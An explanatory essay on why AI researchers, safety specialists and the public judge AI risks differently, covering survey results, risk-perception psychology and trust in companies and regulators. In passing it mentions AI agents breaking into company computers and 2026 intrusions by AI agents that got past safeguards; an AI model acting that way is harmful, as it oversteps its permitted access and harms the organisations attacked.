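O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed researchers in June and July 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* They invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let respondents answer in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

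The UCL team see their survey as a corrective to the AI Impacts survey, which they criticise for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Grace criticises the UCL survey's response rate, which she puts at 4%. The team report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited, compared with 8% for AI Impacts' latest survey. Both rates are low enough to allow self-selection bias, which the UCL team acknowledge.

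The results are compatible because the UCL question measures which worry comes to mind first, while the AI Impacts question measures how likely people think one particular outcome is, including people who would never have brought it up. Similarly, a homeowner may say damp is her biggest worry about her house. If asked, she may also put the chance of the house ever burning down at 2%, and she has probably paid for insurance.

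Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% of the researchers in the UCL survey chose misinformation and fake news from a list of possible harms. Only 9% named misinformation when asked to write in their single greatest worry. Many researchers who didn't name misinformation still considered it a possible harm, so we can't conclude from the 3% who named existential risk that the other 97% dismiss it.

The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), the main coder describes reading thousands of answers and sorting them by hand. The final scheme had 51 categories. Existential risk got 3.4%, but "alignment and control" got another 4.0%, "advanced AI" 2.0% and "disempowerment" 1.0%. Together they come to at most 10.4% (some answers fell into more than one category), about the same as the largest single category, malicious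 use. But if these categories are merged, it would be fair to merge malicious use with misuse too, which would put concerns about people's use of AI well ahead again.

Researchers in both surveys worry more about misinformation than about losing control of AI, though many also think there is a real chance of losing control. AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 83% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. For large-scale manipulation of public opinion the figure was 77%, and for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals it was 46%.

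### Experts who study the risks

People who work on AI risk give higher probabilities of catastrophe than AI researchers in general. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety, the median probability of an existential catastrophe was 25%.

These leaders have probably thought harder about the question than almost anyone. But few people spend their careers on a danger they consider negligible, so a survey of the field would find high estimates even if most people who had considered the arguments had rejected them and gone into other work. The 25% estimate could still be right, but agreement among 59 safety leaders is much weaker evidence for it than agreement among 59 people chosen without regard to their views would be.

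Self-selection can produce even higher estimates among people without expertise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, which used nearly the same question as AI Impacts. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%.

The MIT study of 24 AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, drew on a broader group, including specialists in policy, ethics and risk management. It used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then may revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

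The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions, and a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to 12%. Much of their pessimism was therefore about whether governments and companies would take those precautions.

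These percentages can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' 10%, because the MIT study's definition of a catastrophe includes events that humanity would easily survive, such as a cyberattack that cost $100 billion. The study also had selection effects. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 experts came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Experts rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, so the estimates for weapons came from people who had chosen to work on weapons. The team acknowledges that these selection effects may have raised the estimates, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

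More recent surveys of researchers are small. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow down the most advanced AI, and 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. With so few respondents, the 40% figure could be off by about nine points even if the sample were random. It therefore isn't clear that support for a slowdown has grown among researchers since 2024.

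### Why experts are more hopeful than the public

On most questions other than extinction, experts are much more positive than the public. Pew Research Center compared the two in a 2025 report, using a survey of 1,013 American AI experts and a separate one of US adults. The table shows the share of each group that expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years.

| Effect of AI on | AI experts | US adults |
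|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 56% | 17% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |

Of the three specific areas, both groups were most hopeful about medicine and least hopeful about the economy, but their levels of hope differed throughout. Even among experts, 39% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 64% of the public.

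One possible explanation is that experts know more about AI. Consistent with this, the UCL team found that fewer than 1% of the researchers it surveyed thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. The researchers may have seen more of what AI can do.

Researchers and the public most often chose the same fears about AI: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. This suggests that knowledge doesn't make these fears go away. The public's pessimism also doesn't come from overestimating the technology, since the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project, finds that the public expects slower progress than experts do. Whether displaced workers will find other jobs is a question for economists.

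Self-interest could explain why AI researchers are less pessimistic than the public. Many have salaries or shares that depend on AI's success, and some acknowledge this conflict of interest. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes an interview in which Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. If pay were the main cause, university researchers should be about as pessimistic as the public.

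The UCL figures show that company researchers alone don't account for the gap between researchers and the public. Among all the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. About 77% of the researchers worked at universities or research organisations, and at least 83% of that group must have held this view, even if everyone outside it did too. Researchers in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much, so employers may make some difference. But about 3% named existential risk as their main worry in both industry and academia, according to Karanam. University researchers also have interests of their own, including grants and the prestige of their field, and comparing them with company staff can't reveal the effect of interests both groups share.

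The remaining explanation is selection into the field, which probably explains a good deal. People who find AI exciting are more likely to study it than people who find it sinister. This would explain why experts are more positive than the public in every row of Pew's table, including on matters where they have no special training. It would also explain why safety leaders, who know the technology well, are so much more worried than other researchers, because their field attracts a different kind of person.

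It is hard to tell whether AI researchers are optimistic because optimists choose the field or because of what they learn in it, since people who choose a field go on to learn about it. A researcher could survey students before they choose a specialism and again ten years later. If future AI researchers were already unusually hopeful at 19, their training would explain little of their optimism. None of these surveys allows that comparison, because they all questioned people who had already chosen their field.

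## Emotion and the perception of risk

In the 1970s, experts and the American public disagreed about nuclear power much as they now disagree about AI. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues tried to find out why. For *Rating the Risks*, they asked experts on risk and three groups of laypeople (students, members of the League of Women Voters and of a business people's club) to rank 30 activities and technologies from least to most risky. Participants then gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so 200 meant 20 times as risky.

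The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, and the club members ranked it eighth. The experts rated it much less risky than the laypeople did, but rated X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier. The experts' scores closely followed estimates of how many people each item killed in a year, while the laypeople's scores followed them only moderately.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

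Part of the disagreement was about facts. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were a disastrous one, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The Reactor Safety Study, the main technical assessment of the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people promptly, and put the odds against it in any one year at about two million to one. (The 3,300 leaves out later deaths from cancer, which some respondents may have counted.)

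The other part was about what "risk" meant. Slovic's team had people rate each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether those exposed had chosen the risk, whether they could control it, and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. Many of the ratings were correlated (people tended to see voluntary risks as controllable and well known, for example), so the team could summarise all nine with two dimensions. The first, which psychologists usually call *dread*, covers hazards that seem catastrophic, deadly and hard to control. The second, *unfamiliarity*, covers hazards that seem new or poorly understood.

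The team could predict the students' and League members' risk scores almost perfectly from ratings of dread and deadliness and from people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' scores. A League member and an expert could therefore have agreed on every fact about reactors and still given them different risk scores.

### Where AI belongs

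*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes AI as a typical example of a new and hard-to-control hazard, which would help explain why it alarms people. But it takes this description from earlier research, and the survey it analyses was not designed to measure it. Other researchers have adapted Slovic's method to AI by changing the scales. For example, *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* had people rate how subjective a task was and how risky an AI's errors would be, so its results can't place AI on Slovic's original two dimensions.

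The largest study to include AI on the original scales is *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024). It covered 1,004 hazards, with 2,360 people rating hazards on nine characteristics and another 1,506 rating how risky they were. The two dimensions were less distinct than in the early studies, because the first was at least as closely tied as the second to ratings of how new and how well known a hazard was. Data collection ended in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, so the ratings are a poor guide to how familiar AI seems now.

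Since then AI has become an everyday tool. By March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University, only 27% of Americans said they had never used an AI tool. But AI has probably become more familiar as a product than as a risk, because unfamiliarity in Slovic's sense is mostly about whether anyone understands the consequences. A bookkeeper may use a chatbot every morning without knowing what it will do to her profession in ten years, and economists don't know either.

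AI's position on the dread dimension depends on which danger people have in mind. The University of Zurich reports that most people worry more about AI's immediate risks than about a future threat to humanity. Extinction would be catastrophic and uncontrollable, but a biased hiring program is neither. A single dread score for "artificial intelligence" therefore averages people's reactions to both kinds of danger.

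Even a precise score would not explain why some people are more worried than others. Hussain and colleagues could predict 82% of the variation in average riskiness from the nine characteristics, while *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that such models leave most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. Both may be right, because averaging over hundreds of people removes the differences between them. A model can correctly predict that people on average fear reactors more than bicycles and still fail to predict which of two neighbours fears reactors more.

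Some of the differences in how much people worry about AI seem to have little to do with AI itself. Rafe and colleagues used a Pew survey from August 2024 to sort 5,255 Americans into four groups by their answers about AI's risks. The most alarmed group made up 29% of the sample. People who were more worried about AI also rated speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on local roads as more serious. Speeding is neither new nor mysterious, so the special features of AI can't explain the connection. Some people may see more danger everywhere, or may just be more willing to choose the strongest answer in a survey.

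### One feeling behind two judgements

Risky things tend to be useful, because people ban or abandon things that are both dangerous and useless. Yet the more useful people think something is, the safer they usually think it is. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this as a consistent pattern in research on technologies from genetically modified food to carbon capture.

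In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge a technology's risks and benefits from the same feeling about it. Someone who likes a technology rates its benefits high and its risks low, and someone who dislikes it does the opposite. This shortcut is the *affect heuristic* ("affect" is the psychologists' word for a good or bad feeling). It is much quicker than weighing up evidence, which suggests that people rely on it more when they are in a hurry.

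To test this, the team had 54 psychology students in Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and alcohol. About half could take as long as they liked, while the others had 5.2 seconds per rating, with a countdown on the screen. For each item, the team then calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings, where −1 means a perfect inverse relationship. The average was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it, and the inverse relationship was stronger under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For alcohol, the correlation went from 0.07 to −0.71, but the figures for single items are unreliable because each group had fewer than 30 students. When the team instead calculated the correlation within each student's ratings, the difference between the groups was only borderline statistically significant.

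A second experiment tested whether information about risk would change judgements of benefit. Just over 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student read only one kind of text, which described either the risks or the benefits as either high or low. One text said that nuclear power had a good safety record and strict federal oversight, and did not mention its advantages. Students who read it lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02.

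The effects varied a lot around these averages. Only half of the texts moved the rating they were meant to move. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved in the opposite direction 23%.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading that the risks were high lowered the average rating of benefits by about 1.0 point, and reading that they were low raised it by 0.7. Reading that the benefits were high lowered the rating of risks by 0.6, but reading that they were low did not raise it at all. That last result fits the theory poorly, because people should like a technology less when it sounds useless, and therefore rate its risks higher.

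The effect is therefore real for three of the four kinds of information, but its cause is less certain. As Efendic and colleagues point out, neither experiment showed that feelings produced the change. Some of the change may have come from sensible reasoning. The students judged how much nuclear power benefited society as a whole, and someone who has just learned that reactors cause few accidents could reasonably conclude that society benefits more from them.

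Gabbiadini (2024) found a similar pattern in opinions about AI, with perceived social risk and perceived social value as opposing dimensions. But people's general feeling about AI doesn't determine every judgement they make about it. Americans in the Annenberg survey were mostly positive about AI in medical research and overwhelmingly negative about its effect on privacy, and many people in the 30-country Ipsos survey found AI products both worthwhile and unnerving.

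The affect heuristic matters for warrant because it can make one reason look like two. Suppose a man believes that AI is useless and that it will soon overpower humanity. Each belief may seem to him to strengthen the case against AI, but a useless technology would have trouble overpowering anyone. He should suspect that he formed at least one of them because he dislikes AI. (Trust in the people who run a technology can be a shortcut of the same kind.)

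### What comes easily to mind

People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named *availability*. In one experiment, they asked whether K was more often the first or the third letter of an English word. Most people chose the first, because words that begin with K are easier to recall, but K is more common in third place.

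Availability is often a good guide. A nurse who remembers many patients with flu this month is probably right that flu is going around. But availability misleads when the memorable cases are unrepresentative, as they usually are with AI. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers makes news around the world, while the millions of agents that finish their work without incident get little attention.

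Availability can also make people worry too little. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans short stories about a fictional chatbot, based on real incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of failures that come from developers' earlier decisions, such as how to collect and use data, which users don't see.

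Memories of one kind of failure may also affect beliefs about different ones. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 28% of Americans said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had generated it. That experience is direct evidence that fakes are convincing, and a good reason to be suspicious of the next video. It is almost no evidence about whether AI systems will escape human control, but it may well come to mind when a pollster asks about the dangers of AI. For human extinction, there are no examples to remember. People who judge its probability by availability either rely on films and other people's predictions or dismiss it because it has never happened, and neither is a good way to estimate it.

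### Why detailed stories seem likely

Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing while making it less probable. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, some people estimated the probability of a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The second group gave higher estimates, although any such flood in California would also be a flood in North America. Psychologists call this error the *conjunction fallacy*.

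A story about AI and jobs can have the same effect. Suppose that by 2032 AI agents can do most routine office work, that companies respond by dismissing staff rather than giving them other tasks, and that the dismissals push US unemployment above 10% by 2035. An economist might give the first step a probability of 50%. If it happens, she gives the second a 40% chance, and if both happen, she gives the third a 20% chance. The probability of the whole story is

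0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04

or 4%. The broader event is that unemployment exceeds 10% by 2035 for any reason. It includes this story, but also a financial crisis or another pandemic, like the one that pushed unemployment above 10% within weeks in 2020. If the economist gives all the other routes together a 9% chance of being what first pushes unemployment above 10%, the broader event has a probability of 13%. Someone who finds the story gripping might give it 25% and, if asked separately, give unemployment above 10% only 15%. Those two answers can't both be right, whatever happens to the economy.

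The same mistake may partly explain why AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a higher median probability for extinction from loss of control than for extinction caused by AI in any way.

A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027*, which describes one possible course of AI development step by step, can give readers good reason to worry more. They may learn of a route to disaster they had not considered, and so raise their estimate of disaster in general. They go wrong only if they judge that particular route more likely than disaster by any route. Critics of such scenarios can make the reverse error of dismissing disaster in general because one step is implausible. An implausible step makes that scenario unlikely, but it leaves all the other routes as likely as before.

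### Fewer jobs, but not mine

In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, but 69% of workers were not so concerned, or not at all, that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. Workers were no less likely than other Americans to expect this reduction, so at least 39% of them must have expected fewer jobs without worrying much about their own.

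Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, suggested that people are more willing to predict a tougher market than to imagine themselves losing out. This would be a familiar bias, since people often think misfortune is more likely to happen to others. Availability could add to it, because workers hear about layoffs elsewhere in the news but see the small tasks that AI still gets wrong at their own desks.

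The two beliefs can also be consistent. If a thousand workers all expect AI to eliminate 10% of their jobs, each can correctly think she will probably keep hers. Job opportunities can shrink without layoffs too, if companies stop replacing people who leave. That would mostly hurt people looking for their first job, and the youngest adults in the poll were the most likely to expect fewer opportunities, at 81%. The two questions also measure different things, a forecast and a feeling, so a man of 63 may expect his job to be obsolete in five years and not be concerned because he plans to retire by then.

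Some workers evidently think their own jobs are at risk. The share who were concerned about this rose from 21% to 30% between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share of Americans expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

A pollster could find out how much of the gap is bias by asking workers what share of existing jobs AI will eliminate in the next five years and how likely their own job is to be one of them. In a representative sample, the average answers to the two questions should be about equal. If workers expected 20% of jobs to go but on average put their own risk at 5%, they would be wrong as a group about at least one of the two. They might be too hopeful about themselves, as Triantoro suspects. But they know their own jobs much better than they know the national economy, so they might instead be too gloomy about everyone else.

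### How the same shortcuts produce enthusiasm

These habits of thought don't favour pessimism in particular. In the experiment by Efendic and colleagues, people who read only about a technology's benefits judged it less risky. If people judge AI the same way, an advertisement about curing cancer could make AI seem safer without containing any evidence about safety. The inverse link between perceived risk and benefit was also somewhat stronger among people who said they were in a pleasant mood, so a good mood does not protect people from the affect heuristic.

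A programmer who remembers dozens of times when AI found a bug for her may think too little about failures she has never seen. Stories of a golden age have as many steps as stories of disaster. For AI to end Alzheimer's disease by 2040, someone has to find a treatment with its help, the treatment has to succeed in trials, and patients everywhere have to be able to get it. Each step may sound likely to an enthusiast, but all three together are less likely than any one of them.

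Emotion can affect experts' judgments too. The experts in *Rating the Risks* could base their scores on estimates of annual deaths, but AI researchers have no such estimates for AI's future dangers. Many of them probably chose their field because AI excites them, so some of their optimism may be emotional, like the public's worry.

### What dread can register

Feelings can also draw attention to important things that a count of deaths leaves out. Finucane and colleagues cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who argued that feelings attached to past experience help people decide well, and that people with certain kinds of brain damage decide badly because they lack those feelings.

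One hazard kills 1,000 people every year. Another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million at once. Both kill 1,000 people a year on average, so an expert who equates risk with annual deaths would score them the same. But someone who dreads the second more is responding to a real difference, because a country can cope with the first indefinitely, while the second might also destroy its hospitals and government. In the extreme case, extinction, nobody would be left to recover or learn from the mistake.

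Consent also matters. A motorcyclist chooses his risk and enjoys the ride, whereas people who have never used a chatbot will still live with whatever AI does to their jobs and elections. Some people may also benefit while others bear the burdens, as when an insurance company's shareholders profit from software that replaces its clerks. A person can object to this even if she accepts the most optimistic estimate of how many people AI will harm. A government might also reasonably care about the characteristics that mattered to Slovic's laypeople, such as whether a risk was voluntary and whether it could kill many people at once.

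Dread is a much worse guide to probability. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war, which people dread intensely but consider relatively unlikely. Dread can also rest on false beliefs, as it may have for people who thought a bad year for nuclear power would kill 100,000. It is therefore a better reason to want AI slowed down than to predict disaster.

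## Trust in companies, governments and experts

Most people in the 1970s couldn't judge whether a nuclear reactor was safe, so they had to decide how much to trust the people who ran it. Most people are in the same position with AI. A patient whose hospital uses AI to read scans can't examine the model, so she relies on the company that built it, the officials who approved it and the researchers who tested it.

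Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, proposed that trust in the managers of a hazard matters most when people know little about the hazard. They had 91 people rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, how much they trusted the authorities in charge of each, and how much they knew about it. Trust was strongly correlated with judgements of both risk and benefit for hazards that people knew little about, but not significantly correlated with either for familiar hazards. A sample of 91 could easily miss a weak correlation, so trust may still matter for familiar hazards, though probably much less.

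Trust also accounted for part of the pattern that psychologists attribute to the affect heuristic. Participants who thought a hazard was risky tended to see little benefit in it, but this correlation shrank when Siegrist and Cvetkovich controlled for trust. Someone who trusts the operators of a power station may believe their claims that it is safe and that the town needs it.

Pauer (2024) describes the theory that people who *feel* they lack knowledge rely instead on cues such as the opinions of people they trust. Someone who wrongly thinks they understand AI may therefore not ask whom to believe.

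Relying on trust can be rational. Most of what people know about medicine comes from doctors, and those beliefs are warranted if there is good reason to think the doctors are competent and honest. Similarly, whether the public's beliefs about AI are warranted depends on whether there is good reason to trust their sources.

### Easier to lose than to gain

In a 1993 study of nuclear power, Slovic found that bad events lowered people's trust much more than good events raised it. This can look like a bias, but it is sometimes sound reasoning. Suppose a resident thinks the operator of a chemical plant is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful operator has a 5% chance of a serious accident in any year, and a careless one has a 50% chance. If there is an accident, the probability that the operator is careful falls from 50% to

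(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.09

or 9%. After a year without an accident it would have risen only to 66%, because careless operators often have quiet years too. Once there has been an accident, it takes four quiet years to bring the probability back above 50%.

Later studies found that people's existing opinions also affect how they respond to news. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys about the nuclear and food industries. People who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. Those who distrusted the nuclear industry also thought bad news about it was more informative than good news.

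Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified (GM) food. People with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views. Bad events had a greater effect than good ones among people in the middle, so Slovic's asymmetry seems to hold best for the undecided. If the same is true of AI, a scandal would damage trust most among the many Americans who give middling answers about it.

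People can reasonably interpret ambiguous news in light of what they already believe. But a person who sees every accident as proof of carelessness, and every year without one as luck or a cover-up, could never discover that a company was careful.

### How much Americans trust

Pollsters have asked Americans whether they trust various groups to do different things. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over. The table adds new figures from Gallup and Quinnipiac University.

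| Survey | Whom people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" | 59% had not too much or no confidence |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | The US government "to regulate use of AI effectively" | 67% had not too much or no confidence |
| Gallup, May 2026 | Businesses, to use AI responsibly | 27% trusted them "a lot" or "some" |
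| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | 24% had a lot of or some trust |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | AI companies, to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% trusted them |

The 15% figure is the lowest partly because the question asks about the greatest degree of trust. A diner may trust a restaurant to cook safely without wanting it to write the hygiene rules. On the same question, 20% trusted the federal government with these decisions and 43% trusted independent experts.

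Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error. YouGov's panel is opt-in, and a larger sample doesn't correct for any bias in who joins. Anthropic also had an interest in the results. It published them alongside its own proposals for AI policy, and evidence that the public wants oversight helps the case for those proposals. It is unlikely, though, to have exaggerated distrust of its own industry to make itself look good.

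Trust in the government to regulate AI depends a good deal on who is in government. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. Republicans and Democrats had about equal confidence in companies in 2024, but by 2026 more Democrats (65%) than Republicans (53%) lacked confidence in them.

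Many people want the government to regulate AI even though they doubt that it will do so well. In Anthropic's survey, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. Wanting regulation is consistent with this doubt, since people can think a public service is necessary and still be dissatisfied with how it is run.

Some safeguards depend less on trust. For example, a company that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful whether or not anyone trusts it. Poortinga and Pidgeon found that people considered measures including labels, a test that could detect GM food, and company liability for any damage especially important for maintaining trust in how the authorities regulated GM food. People want similar measures for AI. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, the most popular answer was holding companies legally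 liable for harm, which 47% put in their top three. According to Stanford HAI, 79% of people in the 30-country Ipsos survey thought companies should have to disclose their use of AI.

### Distrust of AI or distrust of institutions

In the same Ipsos survey, from spring 2025, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any of the 30 countries. The average was 54%, and the highest was 81%, in Singapore. Pew found a higher share in the United States that spring when it asked whether people trusted their country to regulate AI *effectively*. In that survey, 44% of Americans said they did and 47% said they did not. Across the countries Pew surveyed, the share who trusted their own country ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*).

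These answers may have more to do with people's opinion of their government than with AI. In most of the 25 countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* reports that people's trust in foreign powers to regulate AI is also related to how favourably they see those powers overall. Americans' general trust in their government is near its lowest level in nearly seven decades of polling, so they would probably doubt its ability to regulate any new technology.

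People who trust institutions also tend to have a better opinion of AI itself. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analysed answers from 32,330 adults in 20 economies. Those who trusted the government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders were more likely to think AI was good for society, though the effect was small. Pew collected these answers between December 2019 and March 2020, well before ChatGPT. Few people at that time can have based their opinion of the military on AI, so attitudes to AI are unlikely to have caused the trust. Something else, such as a generally hopeful temperament, could still have caused both.

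*Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times. People with consistently higher political trust, especially trust in the European Union, were more positive about AI and less negative. Because this result compares different people, it doesn't show whether a person who loses trust in the EU will then become more negative about AI.

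Attitudes to AI may affect trust in regulators too. Poushter and colleagues found that in 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. The gap was 35 percentage points in Greece. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, raise the same problem about GM food. People may accept a technology because they trust its regulators, or they may trust the regulators because they already accept the technology and think there is little for regulators to get wrong.

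Trust in regulators can't explain most of the difference in concern about AI between some countries. In the Ipsos survey, 46% of Australians and 46% of South Koreans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Yet in Pew's survey that year, Australians were about three times as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned about AI.

### Whether familiarity brings trust

People who use AI often are much more likely to trust what it tells them. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of 1,090 Americans. Among those who used AI daily in their personal lives, 80% had some or a lot of trust in the information it provides, compared with 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it.

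NORC suggests that familiarity with AI builds confidence. But the survey measured trust only once, and people who distrust AI's answers have little reason to ask it questions. Education may also play a part, since graduates used AI more and trusted its information more.

In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than others did and worried less about AI's harms. Anthropic thinks their lower worry probably reflects the outlook of people who adopt new technology early. Another result suggests that this outlook also explains their trust in AI companies. The same heavy users were more trusting of every other institution in the survey, including the federal government, and using a chatbot gives people little reason to trust the government more.

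Trends give little sign that using AI makes people trust the companies behind it. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though Pew changed the question slightly. The share with little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly was 59% in both years. Among adults under 30, who use AI the most, Gallup found that trust in businesses to use it responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in one year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Using AI might have built some trust that bad news then destroyed. People can also trust a product more than its maker, as when a driver follows a map app's directions but suspects the company of selling his location.

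All these studies of AI are correlational, a weakness that *Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021) finds in most research on trust and risk. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could take a group of non-users, give a random half of them a free subscription and some training, and compare the two halves' trust six months later.

Even if knowledge did not raise trust, it might make trust less important. Siegrist and Cvetkovich's theory predicts that a software engineer's estimate of AI's risks will depend less on how much she trusts AI companies than the estimate of a neighbour who knows less about AI.

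### From distrust to danger

In *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, Bearth and Siegrist (2021) question the common view that low public trust is a deficit. Distrust is a problem only when the people distrusted deserve more trust than they get. If AI companies are careless, people who trust them are worse informed than people who don't.

Distrust is a good reason to discount a company's assurances, but not to believe the opposite. A used-car dealer will say a car is sound whether or not it is, so a buyer learns nothing from hearing it. She should expect the car to break down about as often as others of its age. If she decides it must be faulty because he praised it, she is treating a worthless statement as evidence. Someone who concludes that an AI model is dangerous because its maker called it safe is making the same mistake.

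Distrust can reasonably raise a person's estimate of the danger in another way, because a careless company will probably build weak safeguards. Her estimate of the probability of disaster should then be

w × a + (1 − w) × b

where w is the probability that the safeguards are weak, a is the probability of disaster if they are, and b is the probability of disaster if they are strong. Suppose a woman reads about a company's conduct and raises w from 30% to 90%. If she puts a at 20% and b at 2%, her estimate of disaster rises from 7.4% to 18.2%. If she puts a at 0.1% and b at 0.01%, it rises from 0.037% to 0.091%.

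Her distrust multiplies her estimate of the chance of disaster by about two and a half in both cases, but the first estimate is still 200 times the second. The difference between the estimates comes entirely from a and b, which depend on what AI systems can do and how hard they are to control. She can learn almost nothing about those things from her opinion of the company's executives.

Distrust is better evidence for some fears than for others. In Pew's February survey, 71% of Americans thought AI would make their personal information less secure. Companies can profit from collecting and selling such information, so doubts about their motives bear directly on this fear. They bear less directly on the fear that AI will cause human extinction, since no company would profit from that. This fear depends more on whether greed, haste or incompetence will lead a company to lose control of a very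 capable system.

Polls rarely separate distrust of people's honesty from distrust of their competence. Quinnipiac University asked how much people trust the leaders of AI companies, without specifying what they would be trusted to do. A respondent who thinks the leaders are liars and one who thinks they are honest but out of their depth would give the same answer. Either kind of distrust is better supported by specific evidence than by a general impression. The intrusions by AI agents in 2026, for example, showed that safeguards at several companies had failed, which is a stronger reason for distrust than a belief that technology bosses are greedy.

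A person who distrusts AI companies has a reason to want independent tests even if she thinks disaster is unlikely, because she can't rely on a company's word that its model is safe.

### When companies warn about their own products

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement, quoted by Rice and Wu, that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Businesses seldom warn of such dangers from their own products, and people who distrust AI companies have to decide whether to believe these warnings.

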